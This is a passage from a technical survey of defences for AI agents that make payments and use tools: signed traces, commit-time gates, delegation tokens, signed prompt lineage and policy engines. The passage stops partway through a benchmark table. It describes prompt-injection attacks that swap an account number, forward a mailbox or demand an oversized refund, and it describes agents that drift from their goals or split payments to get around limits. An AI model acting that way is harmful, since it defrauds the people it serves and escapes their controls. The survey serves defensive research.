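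A validator then checks the trace against five invariants:

- The run starts from a signed permission, under a contract that is in date and that nobody has revoked. The contract fixes the principal, the permitted capabilities and the policy.
- Every action with an effect points to an earlier signed gateway decision that allowed it and whose scope covers it.
- Nothing that follows from a denied request has an effect.
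- Each record contains a hash of the one before it and carries the recorder's signature, so that altering, reordering or deleting records leaves a visible break.
- The inputs that each record declares match the material stored for replaying the run.

If the trace passes, the gateway signs a certificate, which can release the next piece of work. Rhodes and Kang bound the probability that an attacker gets the validator to accept a run that in fact broke one of the guarantees. It is at most

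negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here negl(λ) is the chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash, which is negligible for long enough keys. The term ε_tc is the chance that an effect is missing from the trace, ε_dep is the chance that a step used an undeclared input, and ε_clock is the chance that the recorder's clock ran backwards.

The last three terms depend on how well the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. They describe the final step of the proof as "essentially a union bound", meaning that it adds up the probabilities of the different ways the system can fail. The bound is still useful because it separates the failures that cryptography excludes from those that someone has to prevent by setting up and running the system carefully. For example, if a developer left a second bank credential in a configuration file, ε_tc could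 be close to 1 against an attacker who knew where to find it.

The tests do not cover that term. Rhodes and Kang injected two kinds of attack, with 10,000 trials of each: changes the effector made without a gateway decision, and records that were altered, reordered or deleted. The validator rejected every tampered trace and accepted every untampered one. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this result is true by construction and confirms "the mechanism, not a security property". A transfer made through the bank's website with a stolen password would leave no record in the trace, and the trace would still be valid.

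The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run when the authors' company, AlphaBitCore, ran it on one machine. This overhead increased the running time of the shortest task by 66% and that of a batch of 50 by 4%. A valid trace does not rule out every failure. Failure B, for example, would receive a certificate if the gateway had only Dana's request to check against. Trace completeness also doesn't guarantee that every recorded payment happened, because the effector records each payment before making it and may crash in between.

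### Checking again at the moment of effect

Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, address the gap between check and effect. In their method, the operator starts from the places where effects become permanent, such as the bank's ledger, and works backwards to list every route an agent can take to them. A program then confirms that every listed route crosses a checkpoint. Each route has its own translator, which puts requests into a common form, much as Faramesh does.

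A request then goes through two stages. In the prepare stage, the gate checks it against the grant and the history of earlier actions, reads the current state and issues a ticket. The ticket contains the route, the exact effect, the grant, the version of the target's record and a hash of the history so far. In the commit stage, code placed next to the ledger translates the request again and compares everything in the ticket with the current state. If everything matches, the code uses up the ticket and performs the effect in one indivisible operation. If the ticket covers Acme's entry and somebody has edited that entry since the prepare stage, the version no longer matches and the payment does not go through.

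A ticket for one route does not work on another, even when both routes would have the same effect, because two interfaces may fill in missing details differently. Presenting it on the wrong route cancels it, and the agent has to prepare again.

The ledger returns a receipt for each effect. If a payment may have gone through but no valid receipt arrives, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate rather than failed. This deals with the lost acknowledgement that could cause failure D. The caller must find out what happened before retrying, and a retry with the same task and request identifiers cannot make the payment twice. But an agent that resubmitted the payment under a new identifier would get a new ticket, and only a limit on the total would then stop a second payment.

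Zhu and Wang tested a reference version of the protocol with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, or 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two set-ups, and all 3,464 runs had the expected outcome. Their tests with parts of the protocol removed are more informative. A check on one interface alone gave the right verdict in 576 of the 1,732 scenarios, and a shared policy for all five raised this to 1,440. The 292 scenarios where the shared policy gave the wrong verdict were 96 route switches, 96 changes of state between check and effect, and 100 harmful combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending its contents outside. They also tried 168 faults around the moment of commit, including expired grants, repeated tickets and missing receipts, and each produced the outcome the protocol specifies.

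These numbers show that the implementation follows its specification. Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the scenarios and the expected answers, and they have not released the code or the traces, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests. They state that the proofs assume the list of routes matches the deployed system exactly, so the guarantee does not cover a route that nobody listed. It also does not cover scripts in free-form shell code, unless the operator restricts them to typed operations. The commit step also needs a ledger that can compare and act in one operation, which Dana's firm couldn't add to its bank's systems without the bank's cooperation.

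Each route needs its own translator, so a longer list of routes means more code that has to be correct. With sixty routes, an error in any one of the sixty translators could make a dangerous request look like a permitted one. The extra code also makes it harder to keep the monitor small enough to verify.

Keeping credentials in one place seems more reliable where it is possible, because a forgotten route does no harm if the agent has no credential for it. This would probably work for Dana's transfers. It helps less against leaks, since some ways of sending data out need no credential, such as the `ping` command that carried a secret key out through Claude Code. Someone still has to list those channels or cut the agent off from the network.

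### Combining several checks

A real deployment has several checks, perhaps one each for permissions, budgets and the quality of the data behind a decision. If each check can only halt the agent, combining them is simple. Schneider shows that the combination permits exactly what all the checks individually permit. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows that this no longer holds once a check can change the action.

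In Besanson's example, an agent places orders for stock. A data-quality check replaces a suspect unit cost with a trusted one, which changes the order's value. In one case, the correction raised the value from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54. The authority check had already approved the original order, so a system that ran each check once would have placed the corrected one. Besanson built a scenario to provoke this, always setting the limit between the two values, and found 239 such cases among 10,164 decisions. The average over 30 repetitions was 207.5 cases.

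The remedy is to make the corrections first, then rerun every check on the action that will be taken. This way, none of the 30 repetitions placed an order that broke a rule. The proof assumes that each correction settles after one application and that nothing relevant changes between the final check and the action. Putting the final checks inside a commit step like Zhu and Wang's would, in principle, remove the need for the second assumption.

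The sequence of corrections can also matter. Besanson compared replacing the unit cost and then shrinking the order to fit the budget with making the same corrections in reverse. The results differed at 86 of 243 combinations of values, because an order shrunk to fit the budget at one unit cost may be the wrong size at another. The policy should therefore specify the sequence.

Some systems add the verdicts up into a score, which can turn a veto into a mere deduction. Suppose three checks each contribute 1 if they approve and 0 if they refuse. With a threshold of 2, an action goes ahead although one check has refused it, whereas a threshold of 2.5 preserves every veto. In general, with weights wᵢ and a threshold τ, a refused action can pass exactly when

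τ ≤ maxⱼ Σ_{i≠j} wᵢ

which is the highest score still available after one refusal.

Combining checks also doesn't catch errors that every check misses on its own. Besanson planted wrong but plausible values in the data, and neither the individual checks nor the combination caught any of them. The experiments used synthetic defects in public retail data and involved no language model, so they demonstrate these mechanisms but don't show how common they are in practice. But failure B is also a wrong but plausible value, so adding more checks won't catch it unless one of them compares the value with Acme's actual account number.

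A check that learns from past actions can make such an error permanent. Besanson's data-quality check took its trusted values from data it had previously accepted, so a wrong value accepted once could later replace correct ones. In the daily ordering scenario, this happened an average of 14.7 times per repetition. Trusting a new value only after three consistent observations reduced the average to 0.2.

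Comparing Acme's account number with the one on its last paid invoice has the same weakness. If failure B leads to even one payment, the attacker's number becomes the one on record, and the check will pass the attacker's next invoice and stop Acme's real one. A number that Dana's firm confirmed with Acme by phone before the first payment would be safer, as long as later emails could not overwrite it.

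## Verifying who gave the instruction

The gates described so far check a payment against Dana's grant and assume that the grant is hers. If an intruder gave the instruction, a gate that checks every action will still permit anything within the intruder's limits. The usual evidence of origin is a digital signature, and a chain of signed credentials can carry that evidence from Dana through her agent to the bank. The weak point in the chain is the step where the model turns her sentence into a tool call.

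### What a valid signature proves

In a signature scheme, Dana has a private key sk, which she keeps secret, and a public key pk, which anyone may know. Her device computes a signature σ over a message m, and the bank checks it:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) = accept or reject

Nobody without sk can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, and changing a single character of m makes the check fail. If the bank's check succeeds, someone or something able to use sk signed exactly these bytes at some time.

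The bank needs several more premises to conclude that Dana wants this payment. Someone must have matched pk to Dana correctly, for instance in a registry that her firm keeps. Nobody else can have had access to sk. Her screen must have shown her what the device was signing. The request must also be recent and meant for this bank, so signed requests usually include a time, a number that is never reused and the name of the recipient. Without these, an attacker could copy October's request and send it again in November. Even then, Dana may have misread the request, or signed it because a caller pretending to be her boss told her to.

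A signature also covers only the bytes that were signed. Dana's request doesn't contain Acme's account number, so her signature is still valid in failure B, where an attacker has replaced that number in the email. Acme's signature on its invoice would be more useful, because Dana's firm could detect the change if it already had Acme's public key. But an attacker inside Acme's billing system could get a false invoice signed, and an attacker who persuaded Dana's firm to accept a new key by email could sign one with that key.

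### An intruder in Dana's session

In failure C, somebody else types the request in Dana's session. Whether a signature helps depends on what it takes to use the key. Most web sessions rely on a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. OAuth, the common standard for letting an application act for a user without her password, mostly uses bearer tokens too. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key on the user's device, and the device must make a new signature for every request. A stricter design keeps the key in the protected hardware of Dana's phone and requires her fingerprint before each payment.

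| What the intruder does | Bearer token | Token tied to a key on Dana's laptop | Fingerprint on her phone for each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the token to another computer | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Uses Dana's unlocked laptop while she is at lunch | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Tricks Dana into confirming the payment herself | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* (2026) says that most identity systems check a user once and then trust the session, even at the twelfth step of a long workflow. Agents make this worse because they may keep working for hours after the person who logged in has left. Signing requests on the agent's own server doesn't solve the problem, because a server that signs every request in a logged-in session will also put valid signatures on an intruder's requests.

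### From Dana to the bank

Suppose Dana's agent hands the payment to a second agent that specialises in payments, and the second agent calls the bank. The bank never hears from Dana directly, so it needs to know whose behalf the payment is on, which program is making the request and what limits apply. According to Help Net Security, most identity systems were built to track only one identity, so the agent acts with the user's permissions, which are often broad.

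OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and its designers had in mind a single step from a person to a service. A later standard, RFC 8693, adds token exchange, which can handle longer chains:

1. Dana logs in to an authorisation server that the bank trusts and approves a grant. The server issues her agent a token.
2. Her agent passes this token to the payment agent. The payment agent sends it back to the server as the "subject token", together with an "actor token" that proves its own identity.
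3. The server checks both and issues a new token that identifies Dana and both agents.
4. The payment agent presents the new token to the bank, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and whether the transfer fits the limits.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "bank",
  "exp": "14:10",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "danas-agent" }
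  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1900.00" },
    "creditorName": "Acme"
  }]
}
```

Here `sub` is the person the action is for, `aud` is the service that may accept the token, and `act` is the program now acting, with any earlier one nested inside it. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Dana and the bank cannot distinguish her agent from her. In delegation, a service bases its decision on Dana and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The bank would therefore have a record of Dana's agent but no duty to refuse a chain that included an agent it distrusted. The bank also has to trust the authorisation server for the whole chain, because the server signs the token and neither agent has to sign its own link.

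The payment details follow another standard, RFC 9396 (Rich Authorization Requests). Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "payments", which don't specify amounts. RFC 9396 allows structured objects instead. One of its examples is a payment with an amount, a creditor and an account number, though Dana's grant left out the account number. Each service must define what its fields mean and how to compare two sets of them, which may be harder than adopting the format. *Agent Identity Security*, a blog post from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, also recommends RFC 8707, which lets a client request a token for one specific resource. This would stop a stolen bank token from working at the mail server.

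Many deployments don't have such a chain. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the user's application logs in with an identity provider, but the agents and tools behind it use separate authentication systems. The bank would then see the payment tool's valid credential but no information about Dana.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends carrying the user's details through to the databases an agent queries. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes an example in which sales and finance staff share one agent. Each employee's token includes a department, the platform validates the token before the agent runs, and the databases return only what that department may see. The document store is weaker because it filters by department at the application layer, and AWS advises separate stores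 for customers who need stricter isolation.

Limiting the agent to its user's permissions deals with the colleague who asks it for salaries she isn't allowed to see. AWS's engineers say that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries", which should be true if the services behind the agent enforce them properly. But Dana may pay any supplier up to 50,000 euros, and an agent with exactly her permissions could still forward her mailbox, pay the attacker or pay Acme twice.

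### Passing on less authority at each step

Her agent should therefore hold less authority than she does, and the payment agent should hold no more than her agent. If Sᵢ is the set of actions open to the holder at step i, the rule is

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

Reading Dana's 2,000 euros as a limit on the whole job, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Payee | Limit in euros | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
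| The firm authorises Dana | any supplier | 50,000 per payment | when she changes jobs |
| Dana authorises her agent | Acme | 2,000 in total | 18:00 |
| Her agent authorises the payment agent | Acme | 1,900, one payment | 14:10 |

A transfer of 1,900 euros to Acme at 14:05 is in all three sets. If injected text led Dana's agent to grant the payment agent a limit of 5,000 euros, an authorisation server applying the rule would reduce it to 2,000 euros, the smallest of the three limits (50,000, 2,000 and 5,000).

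Some tokens enforce the rule without asking a server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do so with a keyed hash called HMAC. Nobody can compute an HMAC without its key or work backwards from the result to the key. The bank holds a secret K and issues

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Dana's agent adds a condition by using the old value as the key for the next one, and can add more in the same way:

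s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = Acme")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 1,900")

Dana's agent passes s₂ and the list of conditions to the payment agent. The bank knows K, so it can recompute s₂ from the list and check each condition. The payment agent can add a third condition, but to delete the second it would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. This protects Dana from the payment agent but not from her own agent, which still has the wider token and could hand that over instead.

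Narrowing also can't fix a grant that was too wide at the start. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a model selects the token's scope by comparing the available permissions with the meaning of the task. Cryptography then stops anyone from widening that scope, but it doesn't ensure that the model selected well.

The subset rule has a gap of its own, because it compares each token with its parent and ignores the other tokens from the same parent. Suppose Dana's agent gives two payment agents 1,900 euros each. Both limits are below 2,000, yet together the agents can spend 3,800, which is failure D again. One remedy is to split the budget, so that the limits ℓⱼ of the new tokens satisfy

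Σⱼ ℓⱼ ≤ ℓ

where ℓ is the limit of the token they came from. Dana's agent could give out 1,200 and 800, but then neither payment agent could pay the invoice. The other remedy is a single running total for every token that descends from Dana's grant. That requires a service to keep the total, and some of the appeal of self-contained tokens is lost.

The rule is easiest to apply to quantities such as budgets and deadlines, where it is clear what it means for one limit to lie within another. In *Agent Passport System (APS)*, Pidlisnyi (2026) proposes delegation chains that can't widen in scope, spending, depth, time, reputation, values or reversibility. It is much less clear what it would mean for one agent's values to be narrower than another's, and every service in the chain would have to agree on the answer.

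### Expiry and revocation

A signed token normally works until it expires. If Dana cancels the job at 14:02 and the payment agent's token expires at 14:10, a bank that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept transfers for another eight minutes. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this window but require issuing tokens more often. The bank could instead check every request with the authorisation server, but then no transfers go through when the server is down. Red Hat reports that even expiry checks are inconsistent in practice.

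Another approach keeps the authority out of the token. On each request, the service checks a graph of who has delegated what to whom, so removing a link takes effect at the next check. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) compares the two approaches and describes a graph system that limits delegations by scope, depth and time, though only inside one trust domain. The paper objects that anyone who holds a permission can start a chain, and the delegating agent then extends it, so the data's owner has no separate say. In Dana's case, her firm would have no way to object when her agent brought in an outside payment agent.

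Revocation is more complicated when people share an agent. Dana's manager may have authorised the same payment agent for another job, and cancelling Dana's grant should not cancel his. Zhou and Zhang cite VERA, a system that removes a single link and keeps the shared agent available while at least one independent path of authorisation remains. The bank would then have to check which path a request relies on. Otherwise, a payment that Dana had cancelled might go through on her manager's authority, making the payment agent the kind of confused deputy Hardy described. Revocation only affects future requests, so it can't recover money the bank has already sent.

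### From a signed sentence to a tool call

Suppose all of this works. Dana has signed her request m with her own key, and her agent has signed the tool call c with its key:

Verify(pk_Dana, m, σ₁) = accept

Verify(pk_agent, c, σ₂) = accept

Both checks pass in failure B, where m is "Pay Acme's October invoice" and c is a transfer of 1,900 euros to an attacker's account. Dana also needs to know that c carries out m, which neither signature proves. The model produced c from her request and everything else it had read, and the software around the model signs any call it produces.

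If Dana signed c herself, there would be no gap, but she would have to examine every action, and she probably wouldn't remember Acme's account number. If she signed a set of typed limits instead, code could check c against them, but the transfer in failure B would also pass because it is within her limits.

CTGT, a company that spoke at an International Telecommunication Union workshop, gives an insurance example in which an AI system's false positive carried more than a million dollars of exposure, although the identity and authorisation were valid. CTGT is promoting a standard for the kind of check that it says caught the error, and its slides give too little detail to confirm the case. Such a failure would not be surprising, though, because valid credentials show that a system is allowed to produce an output, which has little to do with whether the output is right.

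### Prompts with a recorded lineage

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, try to bridge the gap by giving every instruction a signed history. Dana's request becomes a root prompt. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, its software creates a derived prompt, such as "search the mailbox for Acme's invoice", with a policy attached. Each derived prompt includes the text, identifier and signature of both its immediate parent and the root. The signature is

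σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins the fields together and K_agent is the agent's private key.

A policy consists of allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C. A derived prompt gets

A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

and the strictest of the three sets of constraints. Before a tool runs, a policy enforcement point verifies the signature on the call and refuses anything that the combined policy denies or fails to allow.

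Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions never grow along a chain, that a denied resource stays denied and that chains have a maximum length. These results follow almost directly from the set operations, so they are easy to check. A fourth theorem states that no descendant can reach a resource that the root denies. Rajagopalan and Rao say it also prevents harmless operations from adding up to a forbidden outcome, but the theorem does not establish this. If the policy allows an agent to read the firm's accounts and to send messages, the theorem does not prevent it from sending the accounts to a stranger.

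The system also protects the agent's stored history with a chain of hashes, similar to the one in Rhodes and Kang's trace, and uses sequence numbers to prevent anyone from replaying an old call. These measures protect well against an attacker who edits the record, but Dana's attacker sends an email. The mail tool returns the email unaltered and signs the result, so the false account number enters the history as part of a validly signed result.

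The signatures don't help prevent Dana's failures A, B or C. In failure C, the agent's key signs even the root prompt, including one that an intruder types. In failure A, the injected order leads the model to derive a prompt that forwards her mailbox. The agent's software signs this prompt like any other, and the prompt's lineage runs back to Dana's request. The enforcement point still refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow her agent to send mail, but it would do the same without signatures. In failure B, the derived prompt transfers 1,900 euros, which the policy allows, so the payment goes through.

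Signatures should matter more when a compromised agent tries to change the policy it inherited. Rajagopalan and Rao say that such an agent cannot do this. In their published algorithm, however, the enforcement point combines the policy attached to the call with those of the tool and the organisation, without comparing it to the parent's. A compromised agent could therefore sign a call with too permissive a policy, and only the tool's and organisation's policies would restrict it. Elsewhere they describe verifying the parent's signature too, but a derived prompt has no field for the parent's policy, so the enforcement point would have to fetch it separately.

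The only part of the design that compares c with m is an optional model, which scores from 0 to 1 how far an operation has drifted from the root prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao treat this score as advisory and call the model "a measurement tool, not a security boundary". This is sensible, but it means that the cryptography does not verify the link between c and m, which is the one Dana most needs.

They report 100% detection across six categories of attack, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They don't say how many attacks they tried, and they promise full details only once a venue accepts the paper. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, on whose platform the system runs. They call the six categories exhaustive, but their representative attacks mostly target passwords and credentials, which a rule can deny by name, and none resembles failure B. They acknowledge this limit, writing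 that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases and uses signed records called mandates. Google published the first version in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. When the user is present, the merchant signs a cart with the items and the price, and the user checks it and signs it with a key on her device to create a Cart Mandate. If she will be absent, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand, which describes what she wants and may include conditions such as a list of merchants and an expiry time. A separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

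The first version mainly covered cards, so it would not support Dana's bank transfer, but the same design could apply to invoices. A Cart Mandate closes most of the gap, because Dana would sign the exact terms of the payment. It could also stop failure B if the seller's signature covered the account number and her firm had the right key for Acme. However, Dana has to check the cart and notice anything wrong with it.

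An Intent Mandate leaves more decisions to the model. In Google's first data format, the shopping agent writes the description of the purchase, based on what the user told it. Dana would be signing the agent's paraphrase of her request, so she would need to check it first. The agent then selects a purchase that fits the mandate. Text on a web page might steer it to a worse, more expensive product that still meets her conditions, and every signature would be valid.

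The mandates may be more useful after a purchase. If Dana disputes a charge, the bank can check whether she signed the cart or only a general description, and whether the merchant changed the price. Today, the bank might have only a card number and a claim that an agent made a mistake.

Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that the new protocols for agent payments still lack the trust infrastructure that markets have relied on for centuries. They cite the security firm Imperva's count that 51% of web traffic in 2024 was automated, so a merchant can no longer assume that a visitor is a person. Fisher heads Integra Ledger and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, and both organisations could gain from building this infrastructure. Their complaint still seems fair, because a mandate can identify the key that signed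 for the seller without giving the buyer any reason to trust the seller.

### Authenticated sources that give false information

Buyers often rely on other people's assessments, which can be authentic but false. Furno and Loia concluded this in a 2026 study in the journal *Information*, where authenticated observers could still submit false assessments.

Fabricating an agent's reputation in a public registry can be cheap. ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where others can leave feedback about them. The blockchain authenticates the account behind each piece of feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single record is enough to fabricate a reputation, at a cost of $0.0027 on the Base network, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. The protocol enforces only one rule on reviewers, that owners may not rate their own agents,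 and an owner can evade it by setting up a new wallet. One reviewer on Base had left 1,181 records about the same agent. The study also found that most registered identities are placeholders with no working agent behind them.

If Dana's agent used such ratings to choose a payment agent, it could verify every signature and still pick a fraudulent one. The study recommends tying feedback to an interaction that others can verify, and limiting how much any one reviewer counts. These measures make lying harder, but a reviewer who had hired the payment agent could still lie about how well it worked.

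### Standards for agent identity

The finished standards are general ones that developers now apply to agents. Zhou and Zhang note that the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1, and that another protocol, A2A, covers communication between agents. Both protocols standardise some coarse scopes and how the two ends authenticate each other, but they do not tie authority to a particular operation such as Dana's transfer.

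Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, would go further. Sharif argues in a draft that today's protocols can't establish which agent performed an action, whether it was authorised to, or whether outsiders can verify the evidence. The draft separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust into five layers. Pidlisnyi's draft from July 2026 describes a passport system that includes signed receipts for actions. Another draft, from September (IETF, 2026), defines an Agent Authorization Envelope with three mandatory parts (a mandate, constraints and a period of validity). These documents are proposals and have no authority as standards, since anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

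The OpenID Foundation maintains a login standard that is built on OAuth and used by many websites. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, describes what developers can already use to secure agents, and lists access control at scale, agent identities and delegated authority among the open questions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents a framework that would let users delegate to agents and restrict their permissions while keeping a clear chain of accountability.

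The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage too. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper asking for comments on identity and authorisation for agents. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, an August post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation.

A bank that adopted the Agent Authorization Envelope could verify who had signed the constraints on Dana's agent, but someone would still have to work out what those constraints should be, based on one sentence about an October invoice.

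## Verifying that an action stays within approved scope

Once somebody has worked out the constraints, checking a tool call against them can be very easy. Google has published a demonstration support agent that reads a customer's return request, works out the refund and records it in a database. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an attack on it in which a customer with a 149-dollar order tells the agent to refund 10,000 dollars. The model might ignore a line in its system prompt forbidding this, so Google puts a gateway between the agent and the database, which applies fixed rules, including transaction limits, to each proposed action. One rule that stops the attack is

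refund ≤ value of the order

The refund amount is an argument in the tool call and the order's value is in the shop's records, so ordinary code can compare them whatever the customer wrote. The condition is closed, meaning that code can look up every term in it without interpretation. But it doesn't guarantee the right refund: if a restocking fee had reduced the amount due to 120 dollars, the rule would still allow the agent to refund 149.

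### From a limit on each call to a budget

Dana told her agent to pay Acme up to 2,000 euros. In Cedar, Amazon's policy language for authorisation, her limit might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"danas-agent",
  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource == Account::"firm-current"
) when {
  context.payee == "Acme" &&
  context.amount <= 2000
};
```

A Cedar rule specifies who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". A program can search a set of Cedar policies for rules that conflict or can never apply.

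Like any check applied to each call separately, this rule lets through both payments in failure D. A running total, which Faramesh keeps as part of its state, fixes this. In Cedar, it replaces the last condition:

```
context.spent + context.amount <= 2000
```

Cedar stores no data between requests, so the calling software must supply the value of `spent`. An out-of-date value would let the second payment through.

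To keep the total accurate, Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the budget before each operation, with the check and the reservation in one indivisible step. The condition becomes

spent + reserved + amount ≤ 2,000

If the bank confirms the transfer, the software moves the 1,900 euros from "reserved" to "spent". If the bank rejects it, the software releases the reservation. If no answer arrives, the money stays reserved until somebody finds out whether the transfer went through. A second attempt in the meantime fails, because only 100 euros is left. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent might react to a timeout by splitting the payment in two or switching to another tool. The budget blocks these attempts too, provided that every tool draws on the same budget.

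Some limits concern combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the firm. *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps a history of each session alongside its budgets and rejects combinations its policy prohibits. One test inserted the attacker's tool calls directly into the agent's run, as though the attacker fully controlled the model. Four of the failures it analysed, or 22%, happened because the policy did not list the combination.

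### Rules about earlier events

Rules that depend on what happened earlier are easier to write in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules for deriving new facts. For example, Dana's firm might forbid transfers into any account that nobody has confirmed:

```
Deny(a) :- Transfer(a), PaysInto(a, acct), not Confirmed(acct).
Confirmed(acct) :- PhoneCheck(p, acct), MayConfirm(p).
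MayConfirm(p) :- Appointed(q, p), MayConfirm(q).
```

The part before each `:-` is true if everything after it is true. The third rule refers to itself, so it covers a chain of appointments of any length, starting from a fact such as `MayConfirm("finance-director")`. Datalog with this kind of negation is suitable for a gate because it always finishes and gives a single answer.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that uses Datalog and first circulated as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS). FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE runs the policy on the relevant facts and blocks the action if any rule derives `Deny`. This enforces the policy as written, provided that every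 relevant action passes through FORGE's monitor and the recorded facts are accurate.

One test of FORGE used MALADE, a group of five agents that look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration to judge whether a drug is linked to a health outcome. The policy required a supervisor's approval before each agent's first look-up. The agents made 40 unauthorised look-ups in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because a blocked agent had to request approval and try again.

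Palumbo and colleagues also used τ²-bench, which simulates customers of an airline and a shop and gives the agent a long written policy to follow. Across three models, task completion rose with FORGE from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Enforcement can help because an action that breaks the policy often also fails the task, and a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct itself. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

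*AgentSpec* (2025) uses simpler rules, each with a triggering event, conditions to test and a response if they hold. The response can stop the agent, take a predefined action or have the model examine and correct its plan. If the model makes the correction, the outcome is not deterministic, even though the test is. Such rules also catch only what their conditions describe. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline, with rules covering destructive file deletion, sending data out by web request and access to system files. The unsafe runs involved agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their goal, which these conditions don't describe.

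Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check the order of events and the values that pass between them. Their system covers the instruction packages, or skills, that vendors now supply for agents, whose documentation often contains rules such as "validate the file before using it". A rule for Dana's payment might be

prec( transfer(account = x), confirm(account = x) )

which requires every transfer into an account x to come after a confirmation of the same x. The shared x matters because an agent that confirmed Acme's real account and then paid a different one would satisfy a rule about order alone. VIGIL turns the run so far into a list of facts and the rule into a logical condition, and passes both to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If the facts contradict the rule, the solver also identifies the call responsible.

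Li and colleagues compared four systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule in a skill's documentation.

| System | Violations detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent, which allows only the calls that its policy lists, rejected many harmless commands because the documentation rarely lists every safe one. The comparison favours VIGIL because Li and colleagues chose and labelled the runs themselves, and many of the violations span several steps. On a different set of runs, where one call is usually enough to identify the violation, VIGIL detected 298 of 300, AgentSpec 290 and Progent 285.

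VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. A model spent 4.05 seconds of that translating the documentation into rules, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. Storing and reusing the translated rules could save most of this time. The use of a model to write the rules is a bigger concern than the delay.

### Where the rule comes from

Dana's request includes a payee and a limit, but an instruction such as "resolve the customer's billing dispute" gives a company's support agent only an outcome. The agent needs this customer's account and invoices and probably doesn't need anyone else's, but code cannot enforce that restriction until somebody specifies it.

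A person can write the rules in advance, so that nothing the agent reads later can alter them. FORGE requires the policy to be fixed before the run, though a model may have translated it from ordinary language. But one set of rules has to serve many tasks. A support agent that handles every customer needs access to every account, and a fixed permission that broad does not limit it to the account in dispute.

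A model can instead write rules for each request. In the system described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a model reads the request and the list of tools, and produces rules such as

allow transfer when payee = "Acme" and amount ≤ 2,000

Ordinary code then checks each call, applying "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocking anything that matches neither. The model writes the initial rules before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so an attacker who controls only that content cannot influence them.

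*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to translate an organisation's written policy once, before any requests arrive. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions that code can test, such as "the user has confirmed this change". The model may only match sentences in the policy to conditions on the list and to tools. At run time, the gate accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user types, so it ignores the agent's claim that Dana has approved a transfer.

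AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, allows a rough comparison of these approaches. Its agents carry out tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, while an attacker's instructions appear in the tool results. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without the defence to the result with it.

| Defence | Measured by | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack | Delay |
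|---|---|---|---|---|
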